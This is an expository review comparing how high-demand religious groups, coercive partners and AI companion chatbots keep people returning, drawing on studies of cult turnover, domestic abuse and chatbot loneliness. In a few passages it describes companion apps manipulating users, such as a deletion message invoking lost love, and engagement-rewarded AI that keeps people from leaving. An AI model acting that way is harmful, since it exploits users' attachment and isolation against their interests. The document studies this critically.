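# Self-reinforcing influence in high-demand groups, coercive relationships and AI companions

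## How influence can preserve its own access

Influence is self-reinforcing when contact makes further contact more likely for reasons other than benefit to the person influenced. A religious group can come to contain everyone a member knows. A violent partner can drive away the friends or end the job that would have made leaving possible. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether chatbots that people treat as friends or lovers keep users coming back in a similar way. The *influencer* is the group, partner or AI system, and the *target* is the person influenced, whether or not anyone deliberately chose that person. *Access* is the influencer's continuing opportunity to communicate with the target. A *return* can be opening an app again the next evening or going back after an attempt to leave.

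Claire, a British woman in her sixties, grew up among Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian group that shuns the members it expels. The elders expelled her when she was 15. Everyone she knew was a Witness, and in *Grieving the Living* (2021), by Ransom, Monk and Heim, she recalls that "the only way back is to go back", which meant sitting at the back of the hall while the congregation ignored her. The elders expelled her again at 30, after she had fled an abusive marriage, and she went back again. She later left by choice because she no longer believed the doctrine.

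Minnie is one of the mothers in *Domestic abuse disclosure in perinatal healthcare settings*, an interview study of women whose babies social services had removed at birth. Feeling trapped and isolated, she went back to an abusive partner because, she said, "that's where I wanted to be".

In 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups*, a high-school student named Nathan says he stayed up at night talking to AI characters on the app Character.AI and felt sad during the day when he couldn't. At a sleepover over Thanksgiving in 2023, he noticed himself wishing he could leave his friends to chat with the characters. He deleted the app the next morning. About a year later he downloaded it again, then deleted it after a few months.

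The amount of harm differs greatly between these cases, and nobody threatened or shunned Nathan. It is an open question whether his return has the same structure as the other two.

### The three settings and how researchers study them

A *high-demand group*, commonly called a "cult", is a socially closed group that makes heavy demands on its members' time, money, beliefs and relationships. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, adds that such groups are "doctrinally authoritarian", and it regards the long-disputed term "brainwashing" as widely discredited. Most of what researchers know about leaving comes from people who have left. Ransom and colleagues interviewed six former Jehovah's Witnesses, four of whom they found through Facebook forums, and the interviewer had left the same faith five years earlier. All six were being shunned by friends or relatives at the time.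 Interviews like these can show why a person went back and what it felt like, but not how often people go back. Memory is also a problem because, as CREST points out, leaving changes how former members see everything that came before.

*Coercive control* is a pattern of isolation, monitoring, threat and deprivation by which one person dominates another, usually a partner. The idea comes mainly from the American sociologist Evan Stark. In his account, as summarised in Burdett's *Understanding Coercive Control Within and Beyond the Domestic Environment* (2023), the harm lies in a repeated pattern, with or without physical violence, that undermines another person's autonomy. He measures its gravity mainly by entrapment, meaning how far the victim has lost the ability to live otherwise. This approach makes access to the victim a central concern. The Advocates for Human Rights' *Coercive Control*,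 a summary of one of Stark's articles, describes a shift in attention from whether victims "leave" to denying offenders access to them. Besides interviews, researchers in this field have shelter and police records, which let them follow large numbers of people over years.

An *AI companion* is an AI system that someone uses for a continuing social or romantic relationship, whether or not the company sells it for that purpose. Character.AI, Replika and Nomi are sold as companions, while ChatGPT becomes a companion when someone uses it that way. 404 Media quotes a ChatGPT user who keeps deleting the app and downloading it again "a day or so later".

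Much of the evidence about people who try to stop comes from Reddit. For *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) searched the Character.AI forum for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", and narrowed 6,133 posts to 318 by writers who appeared to be 13 to 17 years old. Fifteen of these posts (4.7%) described quitting and then going back. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) coded 334 entries from a wider set of forums. Of the 197 that mentioned any symptom, 45 (about 23%) described a relapse. Neither percentage is a rate among users, because both teams searched for people in difficulty, and people who quit easily have little reason to post.

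### A simple model of staying

A few numbers make the shared structure easier to see. The following model is an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities in these units. Let S be the value a person sees in staying. Let O be the *outside option*, the best life the person could have without the influencer, as that person sees it. Let C be the *exit cost*, what the person loses or suffers by leaving, apart from the benefits of staying, which S already counts. The person stays when

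S > O − C.

Suppose S is 5, O is 6 and C is 2. Life outside is better than life inside, but after subtracting C for the difficulty of getting there, leaving is worth only 4, so the person stays. If months of contact then lower O to 4 and raise C to 3, leaving is worth 1, and the person will stay even if S falls to 2.

| Situation | S | O | C | O − C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Stays |
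| Treatment worsens, nothing else changes | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Leaves |
| Treatment worsens after contact has changed O and C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Stays |
| Leaving is free and the alternatives are back | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Leaves |

If the influencer had treated the target this badly at the start, the target would have left. After the change in O and C, the same treatment no longer makes them leave. Staying beats leaving by 1 in both rows where the influencer had something to gain, so an observer who saw only that the target stayed, and how firmly, could not tell that their life had become much worse.

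Influence is self-reinforcing when contact lowers O, raises C or distorts the person's estimate of S, O or C. Claire's upbringing left her with almost no O at 15. Character.AI's account-deletion message, which Shen and colleagues reproduce, works on C by telling users "You'll lose everything" and listing chats, memories and "the love that we shared". Joanne, another of the former Witnesses, had lived in fear of dying at Armageddon. That fear made the outside world seem deadly regardless of what it was really like, and once she lost it she had no wish to go back.

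The same comparison applies to someone who has already left. Some harms of leaving last only until the person returns. Readmission ends the shunning, and opening the app ends the sadness of missing it. Someone thinking of returning therefore compares S with the value of life outside after subtracting the harms that continue while they stay away.

Psychology has a similar, well-tested model. Rusbult (1983), in *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, followed heterosexual dating relationships and found that commitment grew as satisfaction rose, as the available alternatives got worse and as people invested more. Rusbult and Martz (1995), in *Remaining in an Abusive Relationship*, applied the model to intake interviews at a shelter for battered women. Women with poorer economic alternatives and larger investments, such as a marriage, felt more committed to the partner they had just left,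 and commitment helped to distinguish those who later went back. Neither study shows that the partner had made the alternatives worse, since a woman may have been poor before she met him.

In *The Dynamics of Abusive Relationships*, Adams-Prassl, Huttunen and colleagues (2023) linked every police report in Finland to employment and cohabitation records, and identified women who moved in with men whom the police later recorded as violent toward them. They compared each woman with a similar woman who moved in with a similar man at the same time. Over the next five years, the first group's employment rate was 6.4 percentage points lower than the comparison group's, and their earnings fell by 26% of what they had earned before the relationship. These losses began as soon as the couple lived together, often well before any report of violence. They were much larger than the changes when the same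 women lived with other, non-violent partners, so moving in with a man does not explain them. Women who lived with one of these violent men but never reported violence also lost work and pay.

Adams-Prassl and colleagues explain the pattern with a formal model in which an abusive man sabotages his partner's earning power so that she cannot afford to leave once she finds out what he is like. The model predicts that he gains most from sabotage when her prospects are middling. A woman with very poor prospects would stay anyway, while keeping a woman with excellent prospects would take so much sabotage that the household would lose a large income and she would probably realize what he was doing. In the Finnish records, women with middling education and earnings did suffer the largest losses. The records cannot show the sabotage itself, and injury or distress could also make a woman lose her job,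 but it is hard to see why those alone would affect the middle group most.

### How to tell the pattern from valued contact

People also go back to things that are good for them. A patient returns to a good doctor because S is high, and would do so even if other doctors were available. Ordinary commitments are harder to distinguish from abuse because they also change O and C. Spouses pool their money, have children, turn down other partners and sometimes move away from old friends, and each would lose a lot by leaving. Rusbult's results came from ordinary dating couples, so poor alternatives and heavy investment are not by themselves signs of abuse.

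The useful test is whether the person would still return if leaving carried no penalty and the alternatives were restored. The person in the worked example would not, but someone in a good marriage would, because S exceeds O even when C is zero.

Finnish population data come close to providing half of this test, which can't be run on a single person. Adams-Prassl and colleagues found that when women's outside options improved more or less by chance, breakups rose substantially among abusive couples but not among otherwise similar couples with no record of abuse, who if anything became more likely to stay together. Better alternatives allowed people to leave who had been staying for lack of them. *Running on empty* found a similar pattern using questionnaires. Its scale of "nonvoluntary dependence" on a partner was related to people's investments, alternatives and commitment but not to their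 satisfaction with the relationship. This suggests that being stuck with someone is separate from being happy with them, and that a measure of commitment mixes the two.

Habit fits the test less neatly. Someone who opens an app at every bus stop does so without weighing alternatives, and would keep doing it for a while even though leaving is already free. A mere habit fades when the routine breaks, such as when the person moves the icon or takes a different bus, and the rest of their life is still intact. If stopping brings lasting distress, or if friends have drifted away in the meantime, the habit has made leaving harder or the alternatives worse, and it has begun to turn into the self-reinforcing pattern.

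Nathan's case is borderline. He had friends in the same room and could delete the app in seconds, so a lost outside option does not explain his return, but his sadness between chats may. Namvarpour and colleagues collected a clearer example, a post by a teenager who used Character.AI so much that they stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to it.

What the person wants does not settle the matter, because she may want something else if her expectations or her support change. Minnie wanted to go back when she felt that her partner supported her and the professionals around her did not. *Decision-Making and Abuse, What Relationship in Victims of Violence?*, a review of research on abused women's choices, describes decisions to stay or leave as depending on the future a woman expects with or without the abuser and on whether the people around her support her.

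The test is harder to apply when the person believes the doctrine. Sue, another former Witness, did not question anything about the faith when the elders expelled her at 25 over her marriage, and she returned at 26. Even if leaving had carried no penalty and she could easily have made new friends, she might well have returned because she thought the doctrine was true. Two years later she had stopped believing it and resigned. For the test to work in a case like hers, restoring the alternatives has to include a fair chance to hear the arguments against the doctrine.

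### Why no one needs to intend it

Most definitions of coercive control describe purposeful conduct, and the abusive man in the Finnish model is a strategist. Self-reinforcing influence is a broader category, because contact can lower O or raise C whether or not anyone intends it. Even the criminal law on coercive control does not require a plan to trap. Under the 2015 statute for England and Wales, which Burdett quotes, a person commits the offence if they repeatedly engage in controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner or relative, the behaviour has a serious effect on that person, and they know "or ought to know" that it will.

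*Why adolescents stay with romantic partners that use coercive control?* simulates teenage couples and shows that control can reinforce itself with little planning. Each simulated partner expects a certain level of power in the relationship and tries to gain more when they feel they have less than that. Control isolates the other partner and wears down their self-esteem, which makes them more dependent. Their dependence makes the controlling partner feel more powerful and leaves more room for control. Control also works against this cycle by eroding the other partner's affection, which makes them more likely to leave. Over three simulated years, the victim's dependence still tended to rise. The model's rules came from earlier research and workshops with professionals. The simulation shows that these rules are enough to produce the pattern, but not whether real couples follow them.

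In a group, many people may each help keep a member from leaving without any of them intending to. Joanne's mother and daughter shunned her because their religion required it, which meant she lost more by leaving. An AI system can also keep people from leaving without any human intending it, if its training rewards whatever keeps them talking.

Contact with the influencer can crowd out other people and other sources of advice, which lowers O. Intermittent rewards can build an attachment that makes absence painful. The person also puts money and years into the relationship or group, and builds a reputation and shared history there, all of which they would forfeit by leaving. An attempt to leave may then provoke anything from pleading to violence, making C highest at that moment. Repeated contact can also change what the person believes about the influencer, the outside world and themselves,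 so that they judge S, O and C using beliefs the influencer helped to form.

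## How many people leave, and how many return

Most people who encounter a high-demand group never join, and most who join soon leave, so contact does not always strengthen an influencer's hold.

The best figures are for the Unification Church, a religion that Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954. Its young Western followers, popularly called "Moonies", gave up promising careers to sell flowers on the street and agreed to marry people they had never met. Many parents in the 1970s concluded that the church had brainwashed their children. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult sons and daughters and hold them until they renounced the faith.

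For her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, interviewed members of the church, lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time, and followed more than a thousand people who signed up for its residential workshops in and around London in 1979. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, recalls that 90% of them did not join, and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Sexton (1984), reviewing the book in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later, so about four in ten joiners lasted two years.

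These percentages depend on where the count begins. The workshop guests had already agreed to spend two days with the church. Barker also counted from everyone who had visited one of its centres in 1979, and she put the share who had resisted by the mid-1980s at 999 in 1,000 or more, in a passage reproduced in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*. A revival crowd has more in common with these casual visitors than with people who have signed up for a residential workshop. Some of the church's critics nevertheless thought the workshop figure of 4% remarkably high because only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's Christian revival meetings answered his call to come forward, and they then went home to their jobs.

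In the United States, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts through a 21-day sequence of workshops. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he reports that 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. The joiners accepted the church's beliefs no more than the late dropouts did and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. The comparison is fragile because it includes only about nine joiners and about twenty late dropouts. If it is right, the joiners had poorer alternatives to membership before the church had done anything to worsen them.

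High turnover also explains why outsiders greatly overestimated the church's size. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, the chair of an anti-cult group protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because most of those who had joined had since left. Barker (2018) notes in *The Unification Church* that converts were more likely than defectors to be counted, and that Western membership probably never exceeded a few thousand. Barker also found that a large majority of the first cohort of members' children had left.

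### The dispute over brainwashing

The psychologists and psychiatrists who believed in brainwashing mostly built on the work of Robert Lifton, who had studied "thought reform", the political re-education of prisoners and others in Communist China. Margaret Singer, an American clinical psychologist, became the best-known advocate of applying these ideas to new religions. These groups rarely used force, but Singer argued that psychological coercion could work better than force by playing on a recruit's affection and guilt.

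Ofshe and Singer (1986), in *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, describe a programme in which a person accepts a new world view, peers watch the person and report back to the organisation, and the organisation applies psychological, social and material sanctions. They argue that this combination can make someone a "highly deployable agent" of the group.

Barker's own observations lend this some support. According to Sexton's account of her book, the church smothered its weekend guests with affection, never left them alone, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important information. Eighteen per cent of American members said they realised only after joining that it was Moon's church.

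Most sociologists still rejected the theory, mainly because of turnover. They argued that the techniques could not be irresistible if nine in ten workshop guests resisted them, or irreversible if their effects wore off within two years for most converts. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* extends the argument to other groups. More than 57,000 young people joined The Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, but it had only about 3,000 adult members at the end of that period.

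Richardson also questions the foundational research, noting that Lifton studied 40 people but described only 11 in detail. In the early research, even captors who used physical force mostly obtained outward compliance, with little lasting change of belief. Lifton himself objected to the use of his ideas in legal attacks on cults.

Another objection is that supporters of the theory seldom studied current members and relied heavily on former members who had been deprogrammed (Barker 1986, *Religious Movements*). These former members condemned their old groups much more harshly than people who had left on their own. Deprogrammers commonly taught their captives that the group had brainwashed them, so former members who later said this may have been repeating what they had been taught.

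These arguments refute the claim that a group can capture almost anyone, but they do much less to explain the 4% who were still full-time members after two years. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki proposed a narrower theory, that brainwashing is one of several things that can make a religious community hard to leave. Zablocki (2005) stresses that this process does not require anyone to lose their free will and that it acts on people who have already converted, so the failure of most recruitment is not evidence against his theory.

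Zablocki's critic Dick Anthony suggested testing whether the most controlling groups lose fewer members than other groups, as they should if they trap people. Zablocki had no evidence that they did, but he replied that turnover was the wrong measure, since a group can lose most of its recruits and still keep a committed core. He proposed asking members how much money it would take to get them to leave, and checking whether the sum grew over time. That would not isolate the exit cost, C. In the model of staying set out earlier, a person would demand S − O + C, so a contented member with a high S would also ask for a lot of money.

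A falling rate of departure is just as hard to interpret. Suppose 1,280 people join a group. Of these, 1,024 are loosely attached, and each year three-quarters of the loosely attached members still in the group leave. The other 256 are strongly attached, and each year a quarter of those still in the group leave. Nobody's attachment ever changes.

| Year | Loosely attached at start of year | Strongly attached at start of year | Number who leave | Share of members who leave |
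|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 256 | 832 | 65% |
| 2 | 256 | 192 | 240 | 54% |
| 3 | 64 | 144 | 84 | 40% |
| 4 | 16 | 108 | 39 | 31% |

The departure rate halves in four years only because the loosely attached people have left, but an observer might conclude that membership had made leaving harder. Galanter's joiners had weaker outside ties, which suggests that some sorting of this kind happens. To show that contact itself makes leaving harder, researchers have to follow the same people and find that their alternatives have worsened or that they would lose more by leaving, as Adams-Prassl and colleagues did with the earnings of Finnish women.

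### Why researchers mostly meet the people who stayed

Therapists who work with former members often find it hard to believe that leaving is common, because their experience comes from an unusual set of people.

Suppose 1,600 people join a group and half of the remaining members leave each year, so that 100 are left after four years. Suppose also that 2% of those who left earlier eventually see a counsellor, compared with 60% of those who stayed at least four years. The counsellor then sees 30 early leavers and 60 long stayers. Two-thirds of these clients spent at least four years in the group, although only one in sixteen joiners did. A survey of committed members also overrepresents long stayers, because someone who stayed only a month is unlikely to still be a member when the survey takes place.

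Real samples of former members look much like the counsellor's clients. People in a 1994 sample drawn from 101 groups had belonged for an average of 6.79 years, and 43% had reached some position of leadership. By contrast, most people who joined the Unification Church through the workshops Barker studied left within two years. Yet even in the long-staying 1994 sample, 60% had left without formal help from an exit counsellor or mental health professional and without a court order. Results can depend heavily on how researchers find former members. In one survey of 426 former members, 70% had been through deprogramming, compared with 13% in another survey of 301.

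Long stayers still matter, because someone who spent seven years in a group may have lost far more than the many people who spent a weekend there. CREST describes leaving as frequent and normal, but acknowledges that some people never leave. A sample of long stayers can help explain what kept them in the group, but it cannot show how likely a new recruit is to stay that long.

### Does it take seven attempts to leave an abusive partner?

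Advice pages on domestic abuse often state that victims need an average of seven attempts to leave. The University of Warwick, for example, attributes the figure to the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. DomesticShelters.org, an American site for finding shelters, gave seven as the correct answer in *Quiz* (2016), but added that the number was "widely quoted" and that most experts think leaving is hard to quantify.

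In January 2015 Jake Kabrud, a research assistant at Boise State University, tried to find the original study behind the claim that women leave seven times. Bang (2015), in *Looking for a source...."Women leave...7 times...." Citation*, preserves the email thread that followed, in which the heads of several national organisations and some well-known researchers joined the search. Nobody found a source for the figure of seven. The closest match was a 1986 book by Lewis Okun. A later handbook credits him with finding that women left an average of five times before leaving permanently. Jacquelyn Campbell, who has studied battered women for decades, had once looked for the figure of seven in Okun's earlier dissertation on 300 women in a shelter and had not found it.

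DomesticShelters.org later published its own figure in *How Survivors Have Left an Abuser for Good*, which reports that 844 survivors had left and gone back an average of 6.3 times before leaving for good. Including the final departure, they left about 7.3 times on average, slightly more than the earlier estimate of seven departures.

The survey has the same sampling problem as the counsellor. People who answer questions for a site about shelters have probably had a harder time leaving than someone who moved in with her sister after the first assault and never went back. A few people with very high counts can also make an average misleading. If eight women never return and two return 30 times each, the average is six returns, although none of them returned about six times.

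Studies that follow women over time have more hopeful results. In the 2015 thread, Campbell recalled that Okun's research and two follow-up studies of her own all showed that most of the women left their abusers. Her results do not contradict the survey, because she had not counted how many times the women went back first. If a woman goes back four times and then leaves for good, a follow-up study counts her as having left, while a survey includes her four returns in its average. Okun studied only women who had reached a shelter, so his figures exclude those who left without one and those who never managed to leave.

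Some people return more because they have nowhere else to go than because of their partner's hold on them. In another survey by DomesticShelters.org, 43% of respondents said they had gone back after learning that the local shelter could not take them.

### How to measure return to an AI system

Companies that run AI systems can track when users return far more precisely than anyone can track returns to a cult or a marriage. *Churn* is the share of users who stop during a given period. If 1,000 people use an app in March and 400 of them don't open it in April, the monthly churn is 40%. *Session length* is the time a person spends in one sitting, and *frequency* is how often they start a new one.

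Churn can hide a failed attempt to quit. The ChatGPT user who told 404 Media about deleting the app and downloading it again a day or so later would appear in monthly figures as someone who had never left. Session length is ambiguous because someone might spend three hours on a romantic conversation or on a tax return. How often someone starts a session is the most direct measure of return, but it doesn't distinguish people who are drawn back from people who have a lot of work to do.

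*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these measures in a survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they felt dependent. They typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the others used one several times a week. They also tended to say that their use had increased a lot over time, while the others tended to say it had increased a little. Neither session length nor the time since they first tried a chatbot clearly separated the two groups. Milton and colleagues suggest that frequency and changes in use may be better warning signs than long sessions, which have been the focus of laws on AI companions.

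The result is useful but limited, because Milton and colleagues reported only large differences between the groups and could have missed a modest effect of session length. Many participants also counted frequent use as part of dependence, so it is unsurprising that the two went together. The people who called themselves dependent were not obviously trapped. They strongly agreed that chatbots made their lives easier, and most of them firmly rejected the statement that they could not bear to lose access. Some may keep using chatbots because they find them helpful. Only five said they used them for companionship.

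If AI companions work like high-demand groups, most people who try a companion will gradually stop using it, and a minority will use it for a long time and find it hard to stop. If people also leave companions the way they leave abusive relationships, some who quit will go back, perhaps several times.

Usage data so far support only part of this. Milton and colleagues found that about a quarter of weekly users felt dependent, which fits the idea of a strongly attached minority. The share is probably lower among everyone who has ever tried a chatbot. The study excluded people who had already drifted away, so it could not measure how many do. The Reddit studies by Namvarpour, Shen and their colleagues show that relapses happen, but not how common they are.

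A proper test would follow everyone who installs a companion app in a given month, including those who open it only once. It would record each deletion and reinstallation, and ask the same people every few weeks whether they wanted to use the app less. Churn, the rate at which users leave, would not be enough by itself, because a company could truthfully report that 90% of new users leave within a month while many of the remaining 10% were trying to stop and failing. A falling churn rate would not prove that the app was becoming harder to quit either, since the casual users would have left first. Stronger evidence would be that the same people came back more and more often while wanting to use the app less, and that their friendships or other sources of support had weakened over the same period.

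## Losing other people and other sources of advice

People who leave a group or a partner usually need somewhere to go and someone to talk to. If they have lost friends and relatives through contact with the influencer, their outside option, O, is worse. Fewer people can offer them a bed or a loan, or point out that something is wrong. The target then relies more on the influencer to explain what is happening and what life outside would be like.

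The damage can be slow at first. Imagine a woman with six friends, each of whom has a one-in-three chance of being able to put her up at short notice. If those chances are independent, this is how likely it is that at least one friend can take her in:

| Friends left | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a place to stay | 91% | 87% | 80% | 70% | 56% | 33% | 0% |

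Losing the first friend lowers her chances by 4 percentage points, and losing the last lowers them by 33. The same numbers apply if one in three is instead the chance that a friend will notice something wrong and say so. By the time the losses become serious, few people are left to warn her. O doesn't recover immediately when the influencer lets up, because neglected friendships take time to rebuild.

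### How friendships draw people into religious groups

In the early 1960s, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied a small mission of the Unification Church in the San Francisco area. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), they proposed that people convert only after meeting a series of conditions. Some concern the person's earlier life, such as lasting strain and a habit of looking for religious answers. In the later ones, the recruit forms an emotional bond with a member, has no outside attachment strong enough to prevent conversion, and spends a lot of time with the group. Lofland and Stark thought that conversion largely meant coming to accept the opinions of one's friends.

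They also noticed that outside friends and relatives made the most difference when they were nearby and knew what was going on. A recruit's sister who lives in another state and has heard nothing about the group can't argue against it, however close the two of them are.

Stark and William Bainbridge gathered evidence from other groups in *Networks of Faith* (1980). Mormon missionaries, for example, rarely converted anyone by knocking on strangers' doors, but succeeded far more often when they met someone in the home of that person's Mormon friend or relative. This comparison exaggerates the effect of friendship, because a person who agrees to such a meeting is probably already more interested.

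Neither study shows that the groups had cut recruits off from anyone. Many converts, like the joiners in Galanter's study, already had few close ties nearby when they met the group. Ties inside a group can still replace outside ties later. A convert who spends most evenings and weekends with other members has less time for old friends and less in common with them. If she begins to have doubts a few years later, the people she would naturally talk to are all believers.

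### How abusive partners cut off and monitor contact

Abusive people often isolate their partners deliberately, but they don't always forbid contact. In Socialcaretalk's *Coercive Controlling Behaviour*, a British collection of interviews with women who had experienced domestic abuse, a woman named Ana says she was never exactly told that she couldn't go out, but "I would pay for it" if she did. After she went to a salsa class with another mother from school, her husband said he had dreamed that she cheated on him with the teacher. He shouted at her and called her names for the rest of the week. When friends visited, he slammed doors and shouted on the phone. She stopped going out and having friends round.

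Charlotte and Nessa both lost touch with friends because their partners withheld money for phone credit. Tasha's partner stirred up quarrels in her family until they had all fallen out, and told her that her relatives were no good for her. She was left with nobody to talk to, "in our own little bubble", and thought this was how a relationship should be.

Monitoring limits the contact a person still has with others. Women in Socialcaretalk's interviews describe partners who read their messages and emails, checked their Facebook accounts and turned up at their workplaces. One woman, Tina, learned at a garage that her car had trackers and cameras on it. Someone monitored like this may still see a friend but be afraid to ask her for help.

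Isolation also let some of these men control what their partners knew. Yasmin's husband told her that she would end up begging on the streets if she left. She believed him, and had no one to tell her that her prospects were better than that. She found out only after leaving that she could claim child benefit, which had been in his name.

The job losses in the Finnish records may also have isolated the women, since a woman who stops working usually loses daily contact with colleagues.

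### How an AI companion could isolate someone

An AI companion could have a similar effect without threatening anyone or criticizing the user's friends, because time spent chatting is not available for other people. In PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy*, one user attached to a chatbot admits to being "hardly left with any time to talk to my friends". Secrecy may also contribute, since friends who don't know about a companion can't comment on it, just as the distant relatives of Lofland and Stark's recruits couldn't comment on the church.

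If time with companions displaces time with people, people whom researchers assign to use a companion should see less of others, and people who give one up should see more of them. Loneliness is a less reliable measure because it is a feeling rather than a count of friends. A companion might relieve loneliness and so remove the urge to call someone, in which case the user would feel better while O got worse.

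### Do chatbots take time away from other people?

The most direct test of whether AI companions weaken users' other relationships found no evidence that they do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in a broader measure of social health, or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships.

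The Replika users did not lose interest in company either. After a week, they expressed more desire for company and support than the word-game players did (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by day 21. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it for at least a while, compared with 40 of 65 people in the word-game group.

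However, the trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it would miss a true effect of a third of a standard deviation about half the time. Participants also spent ten minutes a day with an app that a researcher had chosen, which is very different from seeking out a romance and spending whole evenings on it.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less (a coefficient of −0.02 for each change). Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

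Press coverage of chatbots and loneliness often cites another result from this trial, that people who chatted for longer each day finished the month lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03) and socialized less (−0.05), even after adjustment for their starting levels. Guingrich and Graziano describe these effects as small. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the conversation topic and whether people used text or voice, but participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose friends were away that month might have felt lonely and chatted more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the link is unlikely to be explained by chatting taking time away from friends.

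The best evidence that AI use displaces time with other people comes from people who stopped using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (a coefficient of −0.10), met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Most of them hadn't been using AI for company, and 84% of participants said they used it most often for productivity. People who gave it up reported asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot.

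This matters for advice as well as company. A colleague who helps with a spreadsheet may also ask how things are at home, and someone who always asks a chatbot instead misses that conversation. But the result is also evidence against a strong trap, since two weeks without AI brought back some contact, and participants were still less lonely two weeks after they started using it again (−0.16). Expectations may explain part of the effect, because everyone knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight. People who couldn't face two weeks without AI also had little reason to volunteer, so the sample may underrepresent them.

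Longer studies find a more worrying pattern but have weaker designs. Moen's evidence review for the app Veisund, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and loneliness predicted heavier use. A self-reinforcing process would produce this pattern, but so would a divorce or a move to a new city that made some people lonelier over several months and led them to chat more.

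Researchers at Aalto University in Finland tried to deal with this problem by comparing similar people. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, they analysed the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users from the year before and the year after each person first mentioned the app. Afterwards, the users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, suggests that effortless support makes human relationships seem more demanding, so people gradually "stop reaching out". But in the team's 18 interviews, users often said they had turned to a companion during grief, loneliness or heartbreak. Even if two people's posts were similar for a year, one of them might then go through a breakup, which could cause both the distress and the interest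 in Replika.

Given these studies, it is fairly likely that AI assistants displace some everyday contact with other people. None of the trials tested heavy, voluntary use of an AI companion, where isolation seems most likely.

### Hiding a companion from a partner

Secrecy is common among people who have both an AI companion and a human partner. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. The report comes from the Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, two organisations that promote marriage. About 15% of respondents often chatted with a romantic AI companion. Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about it, and another 25% said their partner was only somewhat or mostly aware.

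Among frequent users, 42% said that hiding their use took little or no effort. Fewer than a third of regular users called it bad to keep a companion secret from a partner. Even so, 69% of the frequent users who were hiding something said it was important that their partner not discover the full extent of their use.

People who keep this kind of secret still have a partner to talk to about work, money or illness, so they aren't isolated in the way Ana was by her husband. But the partner can't say that the companion is taking up too much time, or notice that the user now takes every quarrel to it first.

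Willoughby and colleagues also found that the heaviest users, about 9% of the sample, had less stable relationships. After adjusting for age, education and several other differences, they estimated that 28% of these users were in a highly stable relationship, compared with 42% of everyone else. The report's summary says that secret companions "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", but its main text says the direction of causation is unclear.

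Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people are in stable relationships and 600 are in unstable ones, and that AI companions have no effect on any relationship. People in unstable relationships are somewhat more likely to try a companion, so 65 of them do, compared with 25 of those in stable relationships.

| | Stable | Unstable | Share in a stable relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a companion | 25 | 65 | 28% |
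| Does not | 375 | 535 | 41% |

This produces almost exactly the gap in the survey, even though the companions had no effect. The same figures could arise if companions broke couples up, or if something else, such as a taste for novelty, led people both to try companions and to think about leaving. A survey that questions each person only once cannot distinguish between these explanations. The heaviest users were also more likely to be highly satisfied with their relationships (57% against 49%), mainly because they were happier with physical intimacy, so they were not simply unhappy people who wanted to leave.

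### People with little company to lose

The case for AI companions is strongest for people who are already alone. Someone who is housebound or recently widowed may have no evenings with friends to give up, so an hour with a chatbot might replace an hour of television.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. UX Tigers, a site about interface design, puts the drop at 7 points on a 100-point scale for both. Watching YouTube videos made no significant difference. When the researchers falsely told participants that the chatbot was human, the drop was 10 points. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that people who were lonelier beforehand also felt better after using the chatbot.

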